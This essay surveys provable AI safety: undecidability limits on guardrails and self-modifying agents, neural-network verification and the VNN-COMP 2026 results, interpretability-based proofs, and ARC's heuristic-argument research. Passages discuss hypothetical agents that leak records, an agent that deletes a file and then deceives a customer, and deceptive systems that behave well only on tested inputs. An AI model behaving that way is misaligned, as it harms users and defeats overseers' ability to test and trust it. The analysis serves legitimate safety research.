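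Suppose the checker accepted a proof of this statement for some x. A search program could go through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first x for which the checker accepts a proof. The program has a fixed length, apart from the roughly log₂ n bits needed to store n (about 20 bits when n is a million). For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits but outputs x, which contradicts the proved statement.

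This proof does not establish what NIST announced. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output x, not about whether x is a request for bomb instructions. A guardrail can block x without proving anything about program lengths. The search also goes through the unacceptable prompts one by one, so the proof works only if a program can recognise them. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would let no attack through, though it would make the system useless.

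Vassilev has a better argument, which doesn't depend on Gödel. The request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a cryptographer or a thief. If all three send identical words, a filter that receives only the words must either refuse the historian or help the thief. More computing power would not solve this, because the filter has no information about the sender.

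NIST concluded from the proof that organisations should employ red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and keep them searching for new attacks. Organisations should also update their guardrails against each attack found, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. The theorem does not support this advice, but it is sensible because people keep getting past guardrails, as they did in Gray Swan's contests.

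### Systems that modify themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) first applies the theorems of Rice and Gödel to fixed systems, then turns to systems that rewrite themselves. An update rule Φ takes a program x and produces its next version, Φ(x). Under certain conditions on Φ, no algorithm can correctly decide for every x whether the two versions have the same safety status, meaning both are safe or both are unsafe.

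The proof assumes that the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour, that the update Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never returns anything counts as unsafe both before and after the update. Whether Φ preserves a program's status as safe or unsafe is then a non-trivial property of the program's behaviour, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for every program.

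Gumbau Mezquita's theorem does not imply his conclusion that even an algorithm told that the present version is safe cannot decide whether the next one will be. His own example refutes this conclusion. In the example, a program is safe if it returns an answer for every input, and the update makes it answer only the input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that is told the present version is safe can predict this and always be right. The theorem still holds in this case, but only because it also covers programs whose present safety is unknown.

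Another update rule does support the conclusion. Suppose an office agent's code contains a program T as a comment, which the agent ignores. The update replaces the agent with one that runs T and then emails a record to an outsider. The current agent is safe, but its replacement is safe only if T never halts, so no algorithm can judge all such updates in advance.

A company doesn't have to accept them, however. It could let the agent change only the wording of its standard replies. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that his theorem need not apply if the system can make only a small, fixed set of changes, though he thinks this gives up some capacity for self-improvement. Alternatively, the system could stop after every change and restart only when somebody has proved the new version safe. That takes time, and some harmless improvements would never be used because nobody would ever prove them safe.

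Gumbau Mezquita also considers verifiers that judge a system only by its behaviour on finitely many inputs. For any such verifier, there is a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others, so a clean test record alone cannot prove that a system is safe. He extends the conclusion to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many inputs. But a verifier that reads the code can reach a conclusion about all inputs without inspecting each one. For example, it can establish that a program with no instruction for sending email will not send any, whatever the input.

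### Finite machines

The halting problem is decidable for real computers because their memory is limited. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it runs without outside input for more than 2ᵐ steps, it must return to a state it has been in before, and from then on it repeats itself. To find out whether it ever leaks a record, we could run it for 2ᵐ steps and watch.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems on this basis, using architectures that always halt and accept only inputs of a fixed length. Both restrictions are necessary. For example, an agent might receive a number n, run T for n steps and leak a record if T has halted by then. This agent always halts, but it is safe on every n only if T never halts. If n can have at most ten digits, there are finitely many cases,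 and a checker can in principle try them all.

Gumbau Mezquita answers with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. In first-order logic, the standard language for statements about objects and their relations, no algorithm can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. For any Turing machine T, the proof constructs a statement that describes a complete run of T and is true in some finite structure if and only if T halts. A checker can therefore examine any one finite system, but no general method can certify properties for finite systems of every size. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI that modifies itself needs a guarantee covering all sizes, because nobody knows which finite system it will become.

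The theorem is correct, but it is a weak reply to Melo and colleagues because it allows finite systems of every size, with no upper limit on memory. If the company caps the agent's memory, the agent can turn into only finitely many different systems, however often it rewrites itself, and the question is decidable again.

Computing time is a much stronger objection. A machine with only 300 bits of memory can have 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a checker can't go through them all. Pérez-Acle proved that no shortcut works for every program. Suppose agents may run for at most a fixed number of steps, and a checker is meant to predict whether each will leak within that limit. An agent can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the prediction arrives before the limit, it is wrong.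 A checker that is always correct must therefore sometimes take roughly as long as the agent is allowed to run. Pérez-Acle built such an agent for each of eight checkers, and only the checker that ran its agent for the full time predicted it correctly.

The barrier for finite machines is therefore computing time rather than undecidability, and similar hardness results exist for neural networks. Großmann describes such results as worst-case and accepts that some restricted systems may be easy to verify.

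### What a fixed list of recipients gives up

Engineers can avoid both barriers by running only programs that come with a proof of safety. Linux, for example, accepts extensions to its core only if an automatic verifier can prove them safe. With better theorem provers, such a rule excludes fewer useful programs, but it will always exclude some safe ones.

A simple class of provable programs shows the trade-off. Suppose the office agent can send email only through a SEND instruction and cannot change its own code. The company lists ten colleagues and requires every SEND instruction to name one of them as a fixed address. The rest of the program may do anything. A checker reads the code once and rejects it if any SEND instruction has a different recipient or calculates its recipient while running. The checker always finishes, and no program it accepts can email anyone not on the list.

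| Agent | Would it ever email someone off the list? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards each complaint to a listed colleague | No | Accepted |
| Runs T, then emails a listed colleague | No | Accepted |
| Would email a competitor after T halts, but T never halts | No | Rejected |
| Replies to whoever wrote, but only listed colleagues can write to it | No | Rejected |
| Replies to customers | Yes | Rejected |

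The checker accepts the second agent without determining whether T halts, because that doesn't affect who gets the email. It rejects the third and fourth agents although both obey the rule. Rejecting the agent that replies to customers is correct under the rule, but this is the agent the company wanted.

The share of safe programs that a simple list includes depends on the programs. Pérez-Acle measured this share for every possible machine of a simple type with three, four or five states. A list that admits only machines without the forbidden action included 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For the rule about secrets, a list of machines that publish nothing included 35.3% of the compliant machines with three states and 10.9% of those with five. These tiny machines are very different from ordinary software, so the percentages are a poor guide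 to it, but the decline suggests that simple lists may exclude a larger share of safe programs as programs grow.

The company can recover some of the excluded agents by moving the check to the mail server, which discards messages to anyone off the list, whatever recipient the agent calculates. For the agent that only listed colleagues can write to, the server never discards anything, so the agent works as before and the company now has a proof that it obeys the rule. The same is true of every agent that obeys the rule, so although no checker can recognise all the safe programs, each of them has a provably safe counterpart that behaves identically.

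This works for any prohibited action that a monitor can recognise and block before it happens. A monitor can block an email to an unlisted address, but it cannot tell from the address whether an email to a listed colleague contains a false statement. Ruling out false statements would require a proof about the neural network that writes the message.

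## Proving properties of a trained neural network

After training, a network's weights stay fixed, so the network is a finite formula that takes inputs of limited size. Its properties are therefore decidable, as with any finite machine, but checking them can take too much computing time. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels for each of three colours, so a practical checker has to cover huge numbers of inputs at once.

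### Neurons that are on or off

A network consists of neurons, which each add up weighted numbers and apply a simple function to the total z. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z is positive, the neuron is on and outputs z; otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Once we know which neurons are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula such as 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5. Standard software can then quickly check whether any input that turns on exactly those neurons breaks a rule such as "the output stays below 10".

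The difficulty is the number of patterns. If 50 neurons can each be on or off, there are 2⁵⁰ patterns, or about 10¹⁵. A computer checking a million per second would need about 36 years.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether some input makes a network break a given rule is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because an input that breaks the rule serves as a certificate. It is NP-hard because a network can encode any list of true-or-false conditions. For example, suppose the inputs a, b and c lie between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. The condition "a or b or not c" fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 for all other combinations of 0s and 1s. To rule out inputs such as one half, the network also computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in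 between.

The network then adds up all these numbers. The total can reach 0 only if some choice of true and false satisfies every condition. A fast method for checking the rule "the total is always above 0" would therefore give a fast way to solve 3SAT and every other problem in NP.

Katz and colleagues also built a verifier that often avoids the worst case. It lets a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, repairs these errors one at a time, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when necessary. They tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, whereas earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 neurons. The verifier proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far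 enough away. In principle, 300 neurons have about 10⁹⁰ on-off patterns, but the verifier could ignore many of the neurons.

### Checking transformers

Most language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in a text. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) examines how hard it is to decide whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. This is a safety question if "accepts" means "leaks a record in reply". The paper proves that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory exponential in the size of the transformer, so no fast algorithm for it can exist, even if P equals NP.

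The reason is that a small transformer can check a very long text. Suppose the text is a list of cells numbered 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, with a symbol in each. The transformer can check that the numbers rise by one and that neighbouring symbols fit together. With N-digit binary numbers, the list has 2ᴺ cells, enough to record the memory of a large computer. A series of such records can describe a whole computation, and the transformer accepts the text only if every step is correct. The shortest text it accepts can be on the order of 2 to the power 2ᴺ symbols long. For N = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸.

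This theorem makes two assumptions that don't hold for commercial models. It assumes that each position attends to exactly one other position, whereas real transformers take a weighted average over many. More importantly, it allows texts of any length, whereas a real model reads a limited number of words at a time. If we consider only texts within a modest length limit, a text that causes a leak is again a short certificate, so the problem is back in NP. It is still hard in the worst case, but we no longer have to consider texts of 10³⁰⁸ symbols.

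### The Alignment Trap

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) draws a much broader conclusion from results of this kind. Yao presents five "pillars of impossibility", each supposedly enough to show that nobody can make highly capable AI safe, and calls current AI development "engineering malpractice".

The computational pillar of Yao's argument contains a correct theorem that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. Yao takes a logical formula with true-or-false variables and builds a policy that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The policy is therefore safe on every input if and only if the formula is always true, and deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete. Katz and colleagues had already proved nearly the same result for the opposite problem, finding a bad input.

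Yao adds that the problem stays hard if we tolerate some errors, but the proof covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ. With 2ᵐ equally likely inputs, a single mistake gives an error rate of 2⁻ᵐ, so a tolerance below that allows no mistakes. For m = 100, the threshold is about 10⁻³⁰. Yao thinks society will demand a far looser standard of one error in a billion. By the rule of three, about three billion random tests without a failure would support that standard with 95% confidence, whatever the value of m. Such tests would have to resemble real use, and Yao argues reasonably that a capable, misaligned system would seek out rare failures instead of meeting them by chance. That is a good reason to want a worst-case guarantee, but it does not rule out such a guarantee for a particular system.

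The geometric part of Yao's argument is wrong. Yao claims that the robustly safe ReLU networks form a set of measure zero, which would mean that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of producing one. A counterexample is the network y = w · ReLU(x) + b, with x between 0 and 1, where safe means that y is always negative. Because y ranges between b and w + b, the network is safe exactly when b and w + b are both negative. If w and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centered at zero, this happens with probability 3/8, and requiring a small safety margin barely changes that probability.

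Yao states in the proof that the safety margin changes continuously with the weights. This implies that a network with margin to spare stays safe under any small enough change, yet Yao then claims that an arbitrarily small change can make it unsafe. The paper's experiment also fits the theorem poorly. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. Yao presents this as evidence that safe policies have measure zero, but it shows only that they were rare in the sample. Rarity alone doesn't stop training from finding them, since training routinely produces networks that recognise cats even though random weights almost never do.

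Two further claims, that training almost never reaches a safe policy and that no finite amount of data can guarantee one, also lose their support because they assume the safe set is thin. The remaining argument, which Yao calls the Enumeration Paradox, is informal. Yao argues that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules, but that teaching a network to be safe would require examples that only a complete list could supply. The same reasoning would show that no network can learn to recognise speech, yet networks often generalise well from incomplete examples. Yao is right that they do so without a guarantee, but this does not make safety "logically impossible".

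### Calculating bounds

In practice, a verifier calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron could have over a whole range of inputs. Take a network with two neurons that do the same thing:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x), y = h₁ − h₂.

The output y is always 0. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, gives a range of 0 to 1 for both h₁ and h₂. Their difference could then be as low as 0 − 1 or as high as 1 − 0, so the method gives a range of −1 to 1 for y. This range is correct but much too loose, because the calculation ignores that both neurons depend on the same x. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, says that methods of this family "can make stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

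Splitting the range of inputs tightens the bounds. If x lies between 0 and 0.5, both neurons do too, so y lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Both neurons also stay between 0.5 and 1 when x does, which gives the same bounds on y. With 100 equal pieces the bounds shrink to ±0.01, although no number of pieces proves that y is exactly 0. The number of pieces also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each input's range into 100 parts gives 10¹⁰ pieces for the five sensor readings of ACAS Xu and 10⁶¹⁴⁴ for a small colour picture.

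Better verifiers keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. When x is never negative, both neurons are on, so h₁ = h₂ = x and y = x − x = 0, with no splitting at all. If a neuron could be either on or off, the verifier encloses its output between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and at least αx, for any slope α from 0 to 1. Subtracting the lower line for h₂ from the upper line for h₁ gives

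y ≤ 1/2 + (1/2 − α)x.

With α = 0 this only establishes that y is at most 1, but with α = 1/2 it establishes that y is at most 1/2. Splitting the input into any number of pieces would not remove the remaining error entirely, so the verifier instead considers separately the cases where the neuron is on and where it is off. Both neurons are on if x is positive and off otherwise, and y is 0 in either case.

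All these methods are sound, at least in exact arithmetic. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the verifier returns "unknown" or splits the problem further. A tool can also run several methods side by side and keep the tightest bounds for each neuron, as in one of the 46 studies reviewed in Newcomb and Ochoa's *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*. Newcomb and Ochoa list scaling to large and complex models among the field's persistent problems.

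### The 2026 verification competition

Since 2020 the developers of these tools have competed in an annual contest, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often around 100 seconds. A tool settles a task by proving the property or finding an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to search for good slopes α, and splits undecided neurons until it settles the task or runs out of time. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

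| Networks | Weights | Property | Proved | Refuted | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | Correct advice over ranges of sensor readings | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for rephrased sentences | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | Same class after small changes to pixels | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
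| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same class after changes to one, several or all pixels | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same class after small changes to pixels | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same class after tiny changes to pixels | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

The first row shows clear progress since 2017. The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per check, many in only a few seconds. A quarter of the properties turned out to be false.

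The number of weights does not reliably predict difficulty. The winner had no trouble with a network of 138 million weights, though some of the tasks for that network change only one pixel, but it failed on more than a third of the tasks for transformers with under 80,000 weights. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines bound such products poorly. The percentages also depend on how the organisers and proposers chose the tasks. For the vision transformers, the proposers had removed the easy cases, which were the images for which a standard attack found a failure or a simple method found a proof.

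One tool, ACT, answered "true" for all 200 vision-transformer properties. These answers may be correct, but the proposers had filtered out the known failures, so a program that always answered "true" might have achieved the same score. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other networks. Even α,β-CROWN made one error, on a set of tasks in which the designers had deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean does for mathematics. Such proofs would also help people trust tools such as Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 settled tasks.

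Even a proof about a trained network assumes that the network in the proof behaves like the one that runs. Many verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them, and the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. An output very close to a limit may therefore satisfy the property in the proof but violate it on the company's hardware. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stronger property, with enough margin to cover the rounding.

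Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them somewhat less accurate. One set of competition networks sorts small pictures into ten classes. A network trained to be robust to changes of 2 brightness steps out of 255 classified 84% of test pictures correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could certify 66% as both correct and robust. With training for changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57% and 35%. Verification was still slow, and across six networks and 60,000 properties, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 5% within 1,000 seconds.

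### From robustness to deception

Most of these properties concern robustness to small changes. For a picture x and a tolerance ε, every picture x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε must receive the same class as x. This requirement is short and exact, and a computer can test it on any given x′, but it applies to one picture x at a time. Proofs for 10,000 test pictures do not cover the next picture the camera takes unless it is almost identical to one of them. The network may also classify x wrongly, in which case the proof shows that it gives the same wrong class to every picture within ε of x.

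Even this property is harder to state for language, because a word can't be changed by 1/255 as a pixel can. The competition's sentence classifiers are about the closest it comes to testing a property related to honesty. Some of them detect whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human, since European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not. The designers took a sentence, generated rephrasings, and used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around these lists. The task for verifiers is to prove that every point in the box receives the same class.

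A proof about the box covers every point in it, but a new rephrasing may fall outside. Most points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. Even a perfect classifier would only recognise the question, and another system would still have to answer it truthfully.

There is no agreed formula for "the agent does not deceive anyone". A rule against stating falsehoods would forbid honest mistakes and still allow misleading truths. Suppose the office agent has deleted a customer's file, and the customer asks whether the file is safe. If the agent deleted the file before the last backup, the reply "we back up all files every night" may be true and still deceive. To rule this out, the formula would have to refer to what the agent represents as true, what the customer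 will conclude from the reply, and whether the agent chose the reply for that effect. Nobody knows how to calculate any of these reliably from the weights.

Großmann finds a similar ambiguity in the word "intention", which can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless somebody chooses among these meanings beforehand, almost any harmful result can later count as unintended. Somebody must also make that choice before verification can start. Aviation engineers could do so for ACAS Xu by giving ranges for distance, speed and angle, but faster verifiers would not help with deception until somebody defines it.

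Testing is not a reliable substitute, because cryptographic results show that a network's behaviour can be hidden from any efficient test.

### Proofs that use a network's internals

Bound calculations work in much the same way whatever a network has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from the weights which algorithm the network has learned. Knowing the algorithm could in principle shorten a proof by showing which cases matter.

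Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a very small transformer trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and on average the networks were right for 99.92% of inputs. All of them used the same method. Attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one in its value, so it goes mostly to the larger numbers, and the network then copies whatever it attends to.

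For the inputs 5, 10, 20 and 21, 21 gets about 77% of the attention. For 20, 20, 20 and 21, it gets only 53%, because each of the three 20s takes a share. The correct answer still gets the most attention, but a small disturbance elsewhere in the network could change the result.

The aim was to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all 64⁴ possible inputs. That is about 17 million, few enough to run the network on each one. The shorter proofs use the explanation to skip most of that work. One relies on the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, then shows that the network does at least as well on any other sequence as on the worst of the simpler sequences related to it.

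| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. Shortening the proof further saves little and weakens the bound a lot. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Proof length is therefore a useful test of an explanation, because one that only sounds right won't shorten the proof without ruining the bound.

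These guarantees cover the whole range of inputs, unlike guarantees of robustness around a single picture, but they concern average performance. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.31% allows failure on almost 5% of inputs, and an adversary would look for those inputs. Gross and colleagues point out that the method works for any score with a formal definition, so it could in principle target rare disasters. Using it to rule out deception would require a formal definition of deception, which nobody has.

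The main obstacle to proving properties of larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call structureless error, which comes from small irregularities in the weights that the explanation doesn't cover. Suppose 100 of these each shift an output by 0.1, up or down. If their directions are unrelated, most of the shifts cancel and the total is typically around 1. A proof can't rely on this cancellation, so it has to allow for a total shift of 10. The problem grows as errors pass from one part of the network to the next. One proof that treated these errors crudely guaranteed an accuracy of only about three in a million for a network that was almost always right. Assuming the errors are unrelated would give a far better figure, but the argument would no longer be a proof.

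*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) later applied a related approach to GPT-2, a real but old language model with 124 million weights and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or parts of words). It extends findings about a single input to a small neighbourhood around it, and tries to certify that the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers that encode the text change slightly. At one of the three neighbourhood sizes, it certified 40% of the 50 samples. The calculation multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2. A factor of 1.5 would have raised the share to 54%, but some certificates were then wrong. With the factor of 2, none of the 450 cases tested on GPT-2 and a smaller model produced a wrong certificate. That is encouraging, but the evidence for the factor is experimental, so it may still fail on other texts.

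## Heuristic arguments as a substitute for proof

The small irregularities that spoil proofs about large networks would mostly cancel out if they were unrelated. Nobody can prove that they are unrelated, but it may be reasonable to assume so until somebody finds a relation. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), a paper from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, studies this assumption as a general rule for reasoning without proof. Under the presumption of independence, we estimate a quantity as if its parts were unrelated, then revise the estimate when somebody points out a relation. The result is a heuristic argument, a structured estimate that falls short of proof.

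### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. About one in every ln n numbers near n is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln n)², which is about 1 in 191 near a million. Adding up these probabilities for every n below a million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

But n and n + 2 are related, because they are either both odd or both even. The chance that both are odd is therefore 1/2, whereas it would be 1/4 if they were independent, so we double the estimate. The chance that 3 divides neither number is 1/3, whereas independence would give 4/9, so we also multiply by 3/4. Every larger prime requires a similar but smaller correction.

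| Relations taken into account | Estimated pairs below a million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,250 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 12,500 |
| Divisibility by 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 | 8,780 |
| Divisibility by every prime | 8,250 |
| Actual number of pairs | 8,169 |

The final estimate is within 1% of the truth, but the first correction, though valid, more than doubled the error. Adding a true statement can make a heuristic argument worse, though it never makes the conclusion of a proof false, so a person could push the estimate up or down by choosing which relations to mention. Christiano and his co-authors therefore left open the problem of finding a heuristic estimator, a procedure that accepts the intuitively valid arguments of this kind but not spurious ones.

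Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments informally. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions one that Erdős and Ulam gave in 1971 for Fermat's last theorem, which states that no cube is the sum of two positive cubes, and likewise for higher powers. The presumption of independence predicts only finitely many exceptions for fourth powers and above, but it predicts infinitely many for cubes, because each doubling of the range of numbers considered adds about the same expected number of exceptions. Cubes actually have no exceptions, for algebraic reasons that the estimate leaves out.

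### Rare failures

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how heuristic arguments could help with AI. Suppose a detector classes an AI system's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million test runs, while observing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

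The estimate is reliable only if the conditions are independent. If one forged message from the director can trigger all three conditions for the office agent, the probability may be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A few million ordinary tests would probably reveal a link that strong, but not one that raised the probability only to 10⁻¹². The evidence for independence therefore has to come from the structure of the network.

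The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour, though the centre has no formal definition of the term. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the idea with the numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion. A number's score is +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The average score of 1,000 random numbers is typically about 0.03 away from zero, and someone relying on the sample would use that average as the estimate for all the numbers. A mechanistic estimate instead presumes that the unexamined scores average zero, so the sample moves it by only about 0.00000003. The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is better here.

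If every score were +1 but nobody knew why, the mechanistic estimate would stay near zero until someone found the explanation, whereas sampling would give the right answer at once. The centre accepts this drawback because a deceptive AI system might behave well on every input that people test, and a method that doesn't count good test results as evidence can't be misled by them.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

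The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

Christiano asked whether the same is true of neural networks. Take a network with random weights, 20 input bits and 10 outputs, and suppose that ten negative outputs at once mean disaster. There are 2²⁰ possible inputs, or about a million. Each output is negative half the time, so an input leads to disaster with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. We should therefore expect about 1,000 disastrous inputs. If the network's responses to different inputs were independent, the probability of having no disastrous input would be

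(1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576 ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

If a network's first output is never negative, that needs an explanation. The output may be a sum of numbers that are never negative, which anyone could confirm by reading the weights.

The no-coincidence conjecture is that whenever a network has no disastrous input, there is a short, checkable explanation of why. More exactly, there is a fast verifier that takes a network and a piece of advice, which serves as the explanation. Every network without a disastrous input has some short advice that makes the verifier accept, but for 99% of random networks no advice works. With 20 input bits, a computer can simply try every input instead, but with 2,000 it can't.

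The calculation above also presumes that a network's responses to different inputs are independent. In wide random networks, they nearly are if the neurons' outputs average zero, as with the tanh function, but not with plain ReLU neurons. If each network responded almost identically to every input, 1,023 out of 1,024 networks would have no disasters, so finding none would be unsurprising.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states the conjecture for reversible circuits, which give a different output for every input. Each circuit turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and the bad event is that an input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, the numbers are the same as in the network example. A circuit that flips every bit never produces the bad event, for the obvious reason that it turns the final n zeros into ones.

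The conjecture requires the verifier to reject 99% of all random circuits. If it instead required the verifier to reject every random circuit that has a bad input, it would imply NP = coNP, which few complexity theorists believe. The post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

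Allowing the verifier some errors matters for safety. Suppose a circuit leaves its first ten bits unchanged and scrambles the other twenty with no discernible pattern. Only 1,024 cases now matter, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of the bad event, so about 37% of such circuits avoid it by luck. The verifier has to accept all of these, and it will probably accept the unlucky 63% too, since nothing in their structure distinguishes the two groups. Acceptance would mean that avoiding the bad event is no longer an outrageous coincidence, but the event could still happen, so the verifier would not be sound.

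### Explanations that nobody can find

Aaronson is sceptical of the conjecture. He suspects that when a network does avoid every disastrous input, the reason may by default be inscrutable.

Even if a short explanation exists, it may be impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything useful from its code beyond its input-output behaviour. Suppose somebody scrambles a network that is safe for an obvious reason. The original network and the scrambling recipe together form a short explanation, which a verifier can check by repeating the scrambling. An inspector who has only the scrambled weights has no practical way to recover either, so the conjecture could be true and still not help that inspector.

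For this reason the Alignment Research Center wants to watch the training process and record structure as it appears in the weights. Keeping the whole record would take a lot of storage, so Eric Neyman, a researcher at the centre, posed a question that Aaronson has publicised. Let x be the full record of training, which has n² bits, and let f(x) be the finished model, which has n bits. Some questions about the model may be easy to answer with x but hard with f(x) alone. Is there always a digest of x, about as long as the model and quick to compute, that makes those questions easy?

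Aaronson's potential counterexample uses the mathematics of RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two large secret primes p and q, and let the "model" be the remainder when bˣ is divided by N. Anyone who knows x can also easily find the remainder of cˣ for any other number c. The remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1) is a good digest. For N = 3 × 11 = 33, this divisor is 20. If x is 1,234,567, the digest is 7, and 5ˣ leaves the same remainder as 5⁷, which is 14. But computing this digest requires (p − 1)(q − 1), and anyone who knows that number can work out p and q. No known method can find p and q quickly for large N on an ordinary computer.

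Another digest might still work, and a quantum computer could factor N. The function is also very different from gradual training. The example is a reason to doubt that every conceivable training process has a usable digest, but actual language model training might have one.

### If somebody settles the conjecture

A proof of the no-coincidence conjecture would support the belief that surprising behaviour has an explanation, and a proof that came with a working verifier would be a step towards formalising heuristic arguments. Neither proof would make any particular AI system safe, because the formal conjecture is about circuits and doesn't provide a way to find the advice the verifier needs. The Alignment Research Center suspects that, if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it. It is hard to rule out that some circuit avoids the bad event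 by pure chance, however unlikely that is. Without a proof, people might have to trust a verifier because it keeps working.

A refutation would mean that every fast verifier either misses some circuits that avoid the bad event or accepts more than 1% of random ones. AI systems that prove famous open problems might find a refutation if one exists. The centre says it might then lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change its research direction. But training might produce only networks that have explanations, and compact proofs about particular networks would remain valid. The refutation might also exploit a flaw in the conjecture's wording that is unrelated to explanations.

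### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 the centre adopted a goal that is easier to test, the matching sampling principle. For any type of network, a mechanistic estimate given a suitable explanation should be at least as accurate as averaging random test runs with the same amount of computing. The explanation can be as long as the network's list of weights and incomprehensible to people, since only a program has to read it. The estimates must be good for randomly chosen questions, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

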